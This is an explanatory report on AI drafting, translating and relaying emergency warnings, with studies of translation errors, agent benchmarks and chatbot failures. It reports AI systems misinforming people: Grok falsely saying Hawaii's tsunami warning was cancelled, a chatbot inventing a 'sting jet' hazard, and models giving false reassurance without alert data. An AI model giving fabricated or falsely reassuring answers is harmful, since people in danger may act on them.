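A language model can turn an official's rough notes into a clear warning in seconds and translate it in about a minute. Both the draft and the translation can read fluently and still get the place, the hazard or the advice wrong. The evidence supports using models to draft and translate warnings within tight limits, but not yet to decide whether to send one.

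### Why officials want help with the wording

Many emergency managers rarely write public alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, gave Grist, an environmental news site, the example of an officer who sent one alert 15 years ago. That officer now faces a chemical plume and has to remember the training while the phone rings and the radio blares. Dale thinks AI would probably write a better alert than that officer. He has used it to draft practice alerts, but he would want to control the sending himself.

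Badly worded alerts have contributed to deaths. After a wildfire in 2017, a heavy rainstorm threatened Montecito, California, with mudslides. Santa Barbara County told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left immediately, and the mudslide killed 23 people.

Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but the experts Grist interviewed were certain that many employees use it anyway, often through free or personal accounts. A ban may therefore only mean that nobody records which alerts staff wrote with a chatbot's help.

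### A flood alert before and after

Grist gave a real alert from a New Mexico county about flooding on the San Juan River to Jeannette Sutton, the researcher whose list of five essential items appears in the previous section. She ran the alert through a model from EM1, which makes AI software for emergency managers.

| Item | County's alert | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Missing | San Juan County |
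| Hazard | "Breeched banks. The water is rising." | Floodwater is rising |
| Location | Missing | Blanks for the flooded place and the evacuation area |
| Action | "EVACUATE NOW" | "LEAVE NOW for higher ground"; stay out of floodwater |
| Shelter | McGee Park, for people, pets and RVs | McGee Park, for people and pets |
| Further information | Missing | Blank for the official source |

The rewrite is much better, and the model was right to leave blanks instead of inventing a location. But an officer still has to supply the most important facts, and the software should block the alert until someone fills in every blank. The model also dropped the mention of RVs, which matters to a family living in one. It told people to go to higher ground and listed the park as open, although nothing in the original shows whether the park is on higher ground.

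Based on the company's own tests, EM1's executives claim their model writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. Sutton's praise for the rewrite is stronger evidence, but EM1 trained the model on her research, so she isn't fully independent. About a hundred government agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none yet uses it to automate extreme-weather alerts.

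### Training a model on 100,000 warnings

*CrisiText*, an academic study by Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025), tested how much a model gains from training on warnings. The researchers assembled more than 100,000 warning messages for 13 kinds of emergency from nearly 18,000 scenarios, most of them drawn from FEMA's archive of past alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each scenario into a sequence of events and wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each event, following FEMA's safety instructions and published advice on tone. It also wrote three deliberately bad versions of each warning, with poor tone, poor advice or both.

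Two crisis communication experts checked 1,000 of the good messages. Five messages gave wrong advice, and another 38 needed small edits. With a sample this size, the true rate of wrong advice could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. At the sample's rate of 0.5%, the full collection would contain about 500 messages with wrong advice for other models to learn from.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the good messages. They scored its warnings from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the reference version. The untrained model scored 0.31 at best, and the trained one 0.44. Adding FEMA's instructions and the earlier messages about the same event raised the score to 0.45.

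The instructions mattered more for emergencies that the training had left out. In comparisons judged by a larger language model, advice from a model given the instructions won 74% of the time for attacks and 63% for tornadoes. A county with its own evacuation rules should therefore give them to the model each time it asks for advice.

The team also trained a model to repair bad drafts, which is closer to how an officer might use a language model. The judge chose the repaired message 85% of the time for its advice and 94% for its tone.

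All these scores measure style better than factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference messages and another language model judged the results, so a high score mainly shows that a small model has learned to write like a larger one. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy. A warning that told people on the east bank to leave when the west bank was flooding would share nearly all its words with the correct version.

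### The Isaias graphic

A factual error of this kind reached the public in October 2026, when Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to help him focus local partners on the risk to their county, then published the resulting graphic. It showed where a "sting jet" might threaten the coast. A sting jet is a narrow stream of violent wind that meteorologists know mainly from winter storms at middle latitudes.

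A meteorologist saw the graphic and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. "It did what he wanted it to do," she told Grist, but the meteorology was wrong.

The emergency manager asked the chatbot for something that would get people's attention, and it made up a hazard that suited the request. Better wording would have made this mistake more convincing. A rule limiting a county's AI tool to hazards in the official forecast for that county would have prevented it.

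### The National Weather Service's translations

Almost 69 million US residents speak a language other than English at home, according to Yoksoulian (2026), *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*. Many of them also read English well, but the rest have had few warnings they could understand.

The National Weather Service started an AI translation programme in 2021 and later hired the company Lilt. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes staff from both organisations, describes how the programme works. Bilingual forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, corrected the model's drafts, and the software stored each approved translation and reused it whenever the same English sentence appeared. By 2023, translating a public hurricane advisory took them five to seven minutes instead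 of 45 minutes to an hour. Language specialists also looked for words that people from different countries would understand. Cuban and Mexican speakers didn't recognise "tronada", San Juan's usual word for a thunderstorm, so it was replaced with "tormenta eléctrica".

Translation software can publish an urgent warning without human review. It reuses approved sentences where it can, translates the rest and posts the result on an experimental website. Lilt's model scored 99% in 2023 on the company's own accuracy measure, which compares the model's words with human corrections. Lilt doesn't calculate that measure for unreviewed translations, such as those in urgent warnings.

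To check those translations, the Weather Service has a different model translate them back into English and compares the result with the original. This can help staff who don't speak the language spot lost meaning, but the automatic scores can be misleading. In one example, the model's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human translator's, but the English back-translation, "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", scored less than 7 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of shared wording on which anything under 15 counts as bad. BLEU is unreliable for such short phrases, so a low score is a reason to check the translation rather than reject it.

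In April 2025 the Weather Service stopped translating because its contract with Lilt had lapsed (O'Malley, 2025, *National Weather Service no longer translating products, putting non-English speakers at risk*). A new rule requiring a departmental review of the parent agency's contracts above $100,000 had delayed the renewal. Translations resumed later that month (NewsNation, *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers*). The new contract paid about $600,000 a year instead of $1 million and ruled out work on new languages before April 2026 (Nextgov, 2026, *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says*).

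By January 2026, 36 local National Weather Service offices and the National Hurricane Center offered translations in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, according to MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps*. Each translation took about a minute, but the public had to find them on a separate website and click through several menus. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended an updated plan that sets out the resources each goal needs. GAO says the Weather Service's parent agency agreed.

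Translated alerts are harder to send to phones because the Weather Service's systems use a basic character set that doesn't include Chinese. Even its Spanish phone alerts avoid some accented letters. A Chinese speaker may therefore get an English alert on her phone while a good translation is available on a website she doesn't know about.

The 2025 lapse had nothing to do with the quality of the AI. An agency that depends on a live translation service should keep copies of its approved sentences on its own computers so it can still use them when a contract or connection fails.

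### Which translation errors change what people do?

A translation error that reads smoothly could get someone killed, while one that sounds absurd may do little harm. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) distinguished between such errors by asking readers what they would do. They had ChatGPT translate an Australian government text on surviving an earthquake into Chinese and Spanish, then showed the translations, without the English original, to about 120 university students who were native speakers.

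| English instruction | Problem in the translation | How readers understood it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to the ground (Chinese) | The verb can mean lying face down | About half of the answers included that position | Dangerous |
| Do not use a doorway (Spanish) | "Door" instead of "doorway" | 44% understood that they should not shelter there | Dangerous |
| Do not use a doorway (Chinese) | An odd phrase that leaves out the frame | 66% understood it | Dangerous for the rest |
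| Proceed cautiously, to drivers after the shaking (Spanish) | "Continue with caution" | About three-quarters thought they should keep being careful, not drive on | Drivers stay parked, with little risk |
| Take cover (Chinese) | A verb often used for covering fire in battle | 94% understood it | None |

For someone in an earthquake, the slightly vague "door" is a worse error than the military verb because it doesn't make clear what to do. A linguist might rank the two errors the other way.

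The researchers kept only the passages that looked wrong, so a full translation would have fewer errors per page. The students also read ChatGPT's output from October 2024. By April 2025 it translated "doorway" correctly into Spanish, but the problem with "drop" remained, even when ChatGPT was asked to revise its work in the style of the best Chinese warnings. The English is partly at fault, since "drop" doesn't tell people which position to take. "Crawl under a table" would be easier to translate and clearer in English too.

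Automatic translation can also introduce errors after an agency publishes a correct message. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a correct Spanish message on Facebook. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that Facebook's automatic translation turned the Spanish for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness" for English speakers. An agency can limit this damage by including its own English version in the same post.

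### Warnings written directly in other languages

A model could also write the warning directly in the language people need instead of translating it. For *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 of the CrisiText messages into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek, and trained one small model on all five languages, including English. They changed the emergency number from 911 to 112, which a word-for-word translation would miss.

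The trained model got higher automatic scores than the untrained one in every language. One native speaker per language then read sets of three warnings for 50 events and chose the best in each set. When the model had the emergency guidelines in its prompt, the Bulgarian reader rejected all three warnings for 13 of the 50 events because of errors in the text. Without the guidelines, the reader chose a warning every time, although some of those had flaws too.

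The automatic scores did not reflect this. On the measure of shared wording, the Bulgarian warnings scored 0.283 with the guidelines and 0.281 without them, so a vendor relying on these scores could have sold the worse version. Only one person read the warnings in each language, which leaves the exact failure rate uncertain, but an agency needs a native speaker to read real output before it adds a language.

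### "Supports 55 languages"

A system that offers many languages can still have the same problem. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an emergency call centre in a US city of 900,000 people, where residents could text 911 in any of 55 languages and software would translate for the dispatcher. Messages from the public contain more slang and typing errors than official warnings do, but the system's failures are also relevant to translating warnings.

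Two native speakers tried the 911 translation system, and both found problems. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and struggled with dialect words and spellings. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The centre's staff had no figures from the supplier on how well it translated any language. People texting 911 weren't told that software was translating their messages and couldn't see the translation, so they couldn't correct it.

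Before sending warnings in Nepali, an agency should ask local Nepali speakers which script they read on their phones. It should also publish test results for each language instead of a combined result.

### Can an AI agent make the decision?

Someone deciding whether to issue a warning has to work out what is happening, where it will go, whom it will hurt and what those people should do. *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN-Bench, which tests AI agents on all four steps. Its 600 questions concern extreme weather in the United States in 2021, and 24 of them each take an agent through all four steps for a single event. The agents could look up weather data and maps and run their own calculations.

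The team tested five existing weather agents and four versions of its own, SIREN. Three of those versions could also learn from earlier disasters. The agents ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the separate questions, and on Gemini alone for the full chain.

| Step | Best score on separate questions | Scores of the best full-chain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the event | 0.544 | 0.342 |
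| Predict where, when and how it develops | 0.285 | 0.167 |
| Estimate the damage and injuries | 0.530 | 0.275 |
| Choose the response | 0.554 | 0.731 |
| Overall | 0.443 | 0.379 |

A perfect score is 1. The scores combine several kinds of marking, so 0.443 doesn't mean the agent got 44% of the answers right.

The most worrying score is in the last column, where the agent got 0.731 for its response to events whose place, timing or course it had mostly predicted badly. "Move to higher ground and avoid flooded roads" is good advice for almost any flood, so an agent can give it without knowing which town is about to flood. An official who read only the advice would overestimate the analysis behind it. The test used just 24 chains, so the exact scores could easily change in a larger one.

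Looking up similar past events helped a great deal. With Qwen, the best version of SIREN scored 26% higher overall than the best rival agent. But the reference answers for the response questions come largely from records of what officials did, so an agent earns marks for repeating their decisions, including any poor ones.

### What SIREN-Bench leaves out

SIREN-Bench cannot measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm. Its questions start from events that happened, and the question about alerts tests which code to apply to an existing alert, not whether to send one. A fair test of whether to send an alert would include many days when no alert was needed.

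It also doesn't measure calibration, so an overconfident agent would lose no marks.

The scoring of numerical answers favours underestimates. Each answer scores 1 / (1 + relative error). If a tornado injured 20 people, an agent that predicted none would have a relative error of 1 and score 0.5, while one that predicted 60 would have a relative error of 2 and score 0.33. An underestimate can never score below 0.5, but a large overestimate can score close to zero. Scoring for warnings should instead penalise underestimates more, because a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

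Finally, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the agents worked on past events, without the delayed readings, missing data and changing forecasts of a real emergency. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are also lightweight models, and much stronger ones now exist. The low scores therefore don't show that AI can't do this work, but agencies have no good evidence yet for handing it the decision. Ni and colleagues intend SIREN only to support the professionals who make that decision.

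### Climate RADAR's rules for handing over

If an agent is given some freedom to act, it needs rules for when to stop and ask. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, a detailed attempt to write such rules. The system combines data on the hazard, the people exposed, their vulnerability and their behaviour into a risk score, which a language model turns into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff.

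Each piece of advice passes through several checks before release. Filters block forbidden content and apply local rules. The software attaches the data sources and the uncertainty, and compares the places and numbers in the text with the risk score. If a check fails or confidence is too low, the case goes to a city official along with the evidence.

The design also lets the system act without approval, but only if its uncertainty is below a set limit, the possible harm (the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard) is below another, and it has not used up its "safety budget". Under the budget, it may notify at most 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes. It must correct or withdraw a message within three minutes if the risk falls far enough, and it always needs an official's approval to sound citywide sirens or open shelters. Within these limits, it could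 move supplies into place, send targeted notifications or suggest routes.

Some of these limits are sensible for a slow flood. Alerting a fifth of the people first makes a mistake easier to correct. But the other 80% of the people in danger then have to wait two minutes even when the warning is right, which is far too long in an earthquake. Automatic withdrawal is riskier, because if the flood destroys a gauge, its readings can look like those of a falling river.

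Lim tested the system with 52 people and in a pilot in one city. The share of people who took the recommended action within the time allowed rose from 42% to 79%, and the typical response time fell from 20 minutes to 12. But in the baseline simulation, people received messages as vague as "Flood risk in your area". A clear message from a human might have produced much of the same gain, so the results are stronger evidence for giving specific advice than for using AI.

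### Does sign-off catch the mistakes?

Lim, Ni and both CrisiText teams rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. That protection is weakest when the officer is inexperienced, which is also when they most need the help. Disaster experts told Grist that an experienced emergency manager could use a chatbot to work faster, but an inexperienced one in a hurry wouldn't know how to judge its output.

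Ayvazyan and colleagues' study of students shows how easily a reviewer can miss an error. Only 13% of the Spanish speakers corrected the dangerous "doorway" phrase, even though they had the English original and knew that ChatGPT had produced the translation. Of the Chinese speakers, 44% thought ChatGPT's second attempt at the phrase was better than their own. It was still ambiguous, but it read more naturally, which seems to have hidden the problem. Distrust also caused mistakes. Among the Spanish speakers who had missed the "doorway" error, 30% called ChatGPT's correct revision unjustified. The students weren't duty officers, but they were studying translation, and no lives depended on their speed.

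Rare errors are especially hard to catch. If one draft in 200 contains wrong advice, as in the CrisiText review, an officer who sends ten alerts a year will see a bad draft about once every 20 years. By then she will have approved dozens of good drafts and may have stopped reading them closely. Agencies could counter this by planting errors, such as a closed shelter or the wrong bank of the river, in practice drafts and recording how many each officer finds.

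Before the software shows her a draft, the duty officer could use the forecast and the map to enter who is in danger, what they should do and by when. The software would then mark any difference between her answers and the draft. This might take half a minute, and it makes her think about the flood before she reads a fluent draft. If she can't answer all three questions, she isn't ready to approve any alert.

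### Templates and locked fields

A safer design gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. Emergencies are unexpected, but the same kinds recur, so officials can write most of an alert months ahead. The county by the river could, for example, divide the work between officials and the model as follows.

| Part of the alert | Where it comes from | May the model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agency's account | No |
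| Hazard | The official forecast | No |
| Streets | The map the officer approved | No |
| Earliest arrival time | The forecast | No |
| Action | A list approved for each hazard | It may suggest one from the list |
| Shelter | The list of shelters now open | No |
| Possible effects of the water | The model's draft | Yes, with the officer's approval |

Requiring the hazard to match the forecast would have kept a sting jet out of the Alabama graphic. It also leaves the officer much less new text to check.

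Locked fields can still contain wrong facts. If the shelter list is out of date, the software will copy a closed shelter into every alert. Templates also work best for familiar events. A flood that carries chemicals out of a factory may need advice that nobody wrote in advance. A model's free draft is most useful in such a case but also hardest to check, so the officer should get the safety advice from a specialist and use the model only to shorten it.

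Templates help even more with translation. If the county has 20 standard instructions and ten languages, it needs 200 translations. Native speakers can check these before the flood season by asking residents what each one tells them to do. During the flood, the software only inserts the street names and times. The county can send any extra sentence later, once somebody has reviewed it.

The FCC has published an order for American phone alerts in 13 languages besides English and in American Sign Language, using prepared templates. Mobile networks have until 12 June 2028 to support them, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Celebrates Expansion of Multilingual Emergency Alerts*.

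### Should an alert disclose that AI wrote it?

Telling people that AI wrote a warning is honest, but it could make some of them ignore it. Ginny Katz, whose consultancy HazAdapt advises disaster officials on technology, told Grist that AI-generated content "does not feel authentic". Other experts thought it was too early to tell how such content was affecting trust in government. Concealing the use of AI is also risky, because people who later discover that a chatbot wrote a faulty warning may doubt the next one.

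Whether an alert needs an AI label should depend on whether a person has checked the text and accepted responsibility for it. The EU AI Act's labelling rule makes a similar distinction. If the duty officer has checked every fact, the alert is the county's own, and the county should sign it with its name. An AI label would use up scarce characters without helping anyone decide whether to leave. The county can explain on its website how it uses AI, and keep each draft and a record of the officer's changes in case of an inquiry.

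Unreviewed translations need a label, because the reader may be the first person to see a mistake. The Weather Service adds a notice that its automatic translations may contain omissions and errors and that the English text is the authorised version. This notice protects the agency more than it protects someone who can't read English. A more useful notice would be short, and translated and checked in advance: "A computer translated this message. If anything is unclear, call this number to speak to someone in your language." The agency would have to make sure that someone who speaks the caller's language answers.

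## What should a chatbot say when asked about a warning?

On 29 July 2025 an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. People in Hawaii had nearly six hours before the first wave. Some users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, about the danger, and Grok falsely wrote that officials had cancelled Hawaii's warning. The table below takes the official events from the bulletins of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), the US office that issues Hawaii's tsunami warnings, and Grok's statements from The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*.

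| Hawaii time | Official events | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | The earthquake strikes. | |
| 1:33 p.m. | The Center issues a tsunami watch. | |
| 2:43 p.m. | It issues a warning and expects the first wave at 7:17 p.m. | |
| 3:23 p.m. | The warning is in force. | Grok later gives this as the time of the cancellation. |
| Later that day | The warning is still in force. | Grok tells a user that the Center has cancelled the warning and "Hawaii is safe". Four minutes later it tells another user, correctly, that evacuations are under way. |
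| 8:09 p.m. | The sea at Kahului, on Maui, reaches 1.74 metres above normal. | |
| 10:38 p.m. | The Center downgrades the warning to an advisory. | |
| 8:58 a.m., 30 July | It ends the advisory. | |

The highest water at Kahului came almost five hours after the supposed cancellation. Hawaii escaped major damage, but anyone who had gone back to the beach because of Grok's answer would have been there when the waves arrived.

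Social media users also complained that Google's AI overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results, gave wrong information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who had added "+ai" to a search to make an overview appear, called it "dangerously wrong". The Star doesn't quote the overviews, so these complaints are harder to judge than Grok's posts. Google replied that Search updates quickly from fresh web content and that people searching about the tsunami now saw a dedicated alert feature.

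### How a chatbot gets a live warning wrong

Chatbots can generally answer questions about disasters well. In *DisastQA* (2026), a test of disaster management questions, the strongest models answered about nine in ten correctly without reference documents, and nearly all when given the right ones. But training data can't include a tsunami warning issued for Hawaii this afternoon, so a chatbot has to look it up, usually by searching the web and writing an answer from the pages it finds.

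Official pages can go out of date within the hour. Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) told people not to return to the areas they had left. The agency's *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025) included a correction, made at 11:25, saying that evacuations were no longer required. The island was under a tsunami advisory at both times, so a chatbot could have reported the advisory correctly and still given the wrong instruction. Both notices also said that a tsunami was "not expected to strike" Hawaii, although waves had been reaching the islands for three hours, so a chatbot that quoted this official statement would have misled its user.

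Missing or confusing times cause more trouble. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) has two dates, 4 August and 30 July, and no time of day. The tsunami bulletins give the time of issue and a schedule of updates every hour or sooner, but no expiry time. Six of the nine gaps between the first ten bulletins were longer than an hour, and the longest was 89 minutes. Software that treated a warning as expired after an hour without an update would have dropped this one repeatedly while it was still in force.

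A search can also return the wrong kind of page. A seasonal outlook that predicts a wet October and a warning that a river will flood tonight may both contain "flood", "high risk" and the name of the same district. An old alert is even easier to mistake for a current one.

Two people who ask the same question may get different answers because their wording leads the chatbot to different pages, or because its choice of words is partly random. Grok also gave conflicting answers after the Texas floods of July 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misinformation is already a problem during natural disasters. AI chatbots aren't helping* (2025). It posted that federal budget cuts were to blame for inadequate alerts, then posted that it had not written this and that no evidence yet tied the cuts to deaths. X users could compare these answers because Grok posts in public. In a private chat,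 usually only the person who asked sees a wrong answer, so nobody else can correct it.

Newer chatbots still make this kind of mistake. KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray* (2026) describes an airline passenger who asked Google's Gemini whether storms had halted flights at Dallas-Fort Worth airport. Gemini said no, although the aviation authority's website showed the halt. When a flight attendant announced it, the passenger still seemed to trust Gemini more.

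His trust is understandable, because chatbots are usually right about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several on fresh news over 14 days and found that 88.1% of 12,600 answers were correct, rising to about 95% for the best models. At 95% accuracy, 500 of every 10,000 people who asked about a warning would get a wrong answer. The figure for warnings could be higher or lower, since the test covered news in general.

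### Flood questions from six African countries

Hezron Ochiel, a Kenyan communication researcher, tested how chatbots answer families who need urgent flood advice and describes the results in the Mail & Guardian. The test scenarios were set in Kenya, Mozambique, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. They included water entering a home at night, conflicting information about evacuation, a phone low on battery, and a family member who can't move easily.

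Most of the 36 responses gave useful first advice, such as moving children away from the water and seeking higher ground. The chatbots did worse when asked whether there was a warning for the family's area. Some couldn't establish whether their information was current, who had issued it, which place it covered or when it expired. The chatbots sometimes presented seasonal forecasts and old alerts in a way that a reader could mistake for an active warning. Some responses listed emergency contacts without enough checking, which is dangerous if a number is wrong. In the best responses, the chatbot said it couldn't confirm a current warning and named an official source.

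The study is too small to show how common each failure is. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, with an average of only one and a half responses per chatbot in each country, and Ochiel says the testing was uneven. A failure that never appeared in 36 independent responses could still occur in about one in 12 responses. Ochiel calls the study exploratory and did not design it to rank the chatbots. The study is still good evidence that these failures happen, and its distinction between general advice and live facts fits what happened in Hawaii.

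### A larger test with real alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measures how often an assistant suggests that all is calm while an official alert is in force. Fadurudeen recorded alerts from the US National Weather Service in October 2026 and replayed them to an assistant he had built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some versions the model had access to the alerts, and in others it had only the season and current weather.

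| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Rated a quiet place as having some hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, but an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |
| Alerts, with a neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| Alerts, with the assistant's full prompt | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |

The second row is the most useful for developers. Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see alerts didn't reduce false reassurance. Only 12 of the 69 responses admitted this, and 31 still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. The increase from 26 to 31 could easily be chance.

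Supplying the alerts stopped the model from giving false reassurance, but it still reported hazards in places with no alerts. Almost all of these were "minor" ratings, and adding one sentence that told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts cut them from 28 to 10. A false "minor" rating is a small error, but a user who gets one every day may stop paying attention.

Fadurudeen labelled all the responses himself, and he rewrote his categories after a first pass found false reassurance in 9.1% of the full system's responses. The figure was zero under the new categories. Three of those 66 responses still downplayed the alert, and three more requests failed and returned nothing. The alerts included almost no tornadoes or tropical storms, and none had the highest severity. The difference between having and not having alerts is too large for these problems to explain, but the zeros don't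 prove that the full system is safe.

### Five facts and the time of the check

Anyone who asks about a warning needs to know who issued it, when it was issued, which area it covers, when it expires and what instructions it contains. At 4 p.m. on 29 July 2025, a chatbot could have given all five details for a warning in Hawaii.

| Fact | Answer at 4 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Who issued it | The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center |
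| When | At 2:43 p.m., confirmed at 3:51 p.m. |
| For which area | All coasts of Hawaii |
| Until when | No end time; in force until the Center changes or ends it |
| What to do | Act urgently to protect lives; follow the county's evacuation instructions |

The fourth answer matters because a chatbot that finds no end time may guess one. The chatbot would have needed a second source for the fifth, because the Center writes its bulletins for emergency managers and leaves evacuation instructions to others.

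The answer should also say when the chatbot checked the warning, because a reply can stay on a phone screen for hours after the warning changes. It should give the official grade and explain it briefly, because someone told only that "there is a tsunami alert" can't tell whether it is a warning or an advisory. According to KQED, officials usually urge people to move to high ground or inland during a tsunami warning, but may only close beaches and harbours during an advisory.

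### "I found no warning" does not mean "you are safe"

A chatbot may find no warning because none exists, because the official source didn't respond, or because the chatbot has no source for the country in question. Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". The wording could be as follows.

| What happened | What the chatbot should say |
|---|---|
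| The official source responded and lists no warning for the place | "At 5:31 AM the county had no flood warning for Mill Street. Water can rise before a warning comes, so move to higher ground if you see it rising." |
| The official source did not respond | "I can't check for warnings right now. There may be one in force." |
| The chatbot has no official source for the country | "I can't see official warnings for your area. Listen to local radio or ask your local disaster office." |

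Even a confirmed absence of warnings is weak evidence of safety for someone who can see floodwater. Suppose officials warn before 80% of floods, and a warning is also in force on 5% of nights when a street doesn't flood. On a rainy night with a 1% chance of flooding, the absence of a warning lowers that chance to about 0.2%. A resident who sees water crossing the road may already have a 50% chance of a flooded home, and the absence of a warning lowers that only to about 17%. In Valencia, water had been running through the streets for more than an hour before the first phone alert.

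If a search finds no warning, the chatbot should never tell the user there is "no immediate threat". It should give more weight to what the user can see than to the lack of a warning.

### When there is no time to visit a website

A parent with water coming through the door may not have the time, battery or signal to read an official website. Developers may still be tempted to send every question about danger to one, because this protects them from giving bad advice.

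Researchers who grade emergency advice disagree about how much a referral is worth. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of an offline first-aid assistant, gives at most 2 out of 5 to an answer that only says to call the emergency services. But *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of AI advice, treats "call 911" as the correct answer when danger is imminent, as with a sudden, terrible headache that could be a bleed in the brain, which nobody can treat at home. Both positions are reasonable, because the patient with the headache needs an ambulance, while a family in a flood can do something useful before help comes, and the emergency line may be busy. A link to a website helps either of them much less than a phone call does.

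Detailed advice has risks too. The fine-tuned versions of the HandsOnAid assistant averaged only about 2.3 out of 5, and at least one judge flagged a serious safety error in nine of the better version's 41 answers. Larger online models may do much better, but even they can't check whether the stairs are sound or the road outside is flooded. General advice that suits almost any house, such as keeping children out of floodwater, is safer than directions to the shelter.

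Companies' rules for their models address part of this problem. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, tells Claude always to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business running the chatbot has restricted what Claude can do. For instance, if an airline has told Claude not to discuss current weather, a customer who writes that her car is filling with water should still get help. The rule's weakness is that it requires only one of the two responses, so Claude could comply by giving just a phone number.

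*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, quotes a more cautious rule. Under this rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but add a disclaimer and keep its advice generic. Judges found that a model broke the rule by giving detailed CPR instructions to someone whose friend had drowned. Generic advice is often enough in a flood, but keeping advice generic would be a poor reason to withhold the steps of CPR.

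The better approach is to give brief safety advice first and the status of the warning second. Suppose that at 5:30 a.m. on the night of the county's flood, a resident of Mill Street writes that water is coming under the front door, that she has two children with her, and asks whether there is a flood warning. The chatbot could reply:

> Take the children upstairs now. Bring your phone and any medicines. Don't touch switches or plugs while standing in water, and don't go into a basement or garage. If you can't get upstairs, or you feel trapped, call 911. Yes, there is a flood warning for Mill Street. Alder County Emergency Management issued it at 2:25 AM and updated it at 3:15 AM. It runs until 8 AM unless the county changes it. The county told people to leave for the high school, but that was before water reached your home. If the street is flooded, stay upstairs and ask 911 before going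 out. I checked at 5:31 AM.

The first paragraph doesn't depend on the warning, so it can appear while the software is still checking. If the check fails, the chatbot should say so in the second paragraph, and the advice in the first still applies.

The chatbot's advice to "go upstairs" conflicts with the county's instruction to "leave". That instruction made sense when the street was dry, but walking out with two children could now be more dangerous than staying. The chatbot shouldn't hide the official instruction or repeat it as if nothing had changed. It would be better if the county's own update included a line for people who were too late to leave, so that the chatbot could copy it instead of departing from the official advice.

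### Getting the facts from live feeds

Many authorities publish their alerts as live feeds in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the format from the county's example. A chatbot can get the facts from such a feed instead of searching web pages. Each time someone asks, ordinary software can fetch the current alerts, remove tests and any alert that a later message has replaced or cancelled, and keep those that cover the user's location. The software can then copy the sender, time, area, expiry and instruction into the reply, so the language model writes only the sentences around them.

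Skipping one of these steps can cause serious errors. Fadurudeen's first collection included ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests. He noticed only because the model identified one as a test. His assistant also gave the model each alert's headline but not the official instructions, so the model couldn't report what the authorities had told people to do.

The chatbot should also confirm the location when there is any doubt, because a user in Chicago may be asking about her mother in Hilo. Fadurudeen used a point in the city centre, but such a point may lie outside a warning area that includes the user's street.

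The danger may continue after an alert expires. If the county's alert expires at 8 a.m. without an update, the chatbot should say that the alert has expired and that it has found no all-clear.

Google already does much of this outside its chatbot. In July 2026, Google said Search, Maps and Android could show official alerts from CAP feeds in over 90 countries, and it asked more countries to publish feeds. That is roughly half the world's countries, though some of the others may publish feeds that Google hasn't added.

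Even in countries with a feed, Google says it can't guarantee that users will see every alert. Google also shows SOS Alerts, which collect official updates and emergency numbers during a crisis. According to its *SOS Alerts FAQs*, Google decides whether to show one based on factors such as internet access in the area, the official content available and the impact on the ground. A small flood that threatens one street might not qualify, so the absence of an alert on a search page doesn't mean the area is safe.

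OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option for adults to name someone whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in a personal crisis. The feature doesn't tell people whether a flood warning applies to them.

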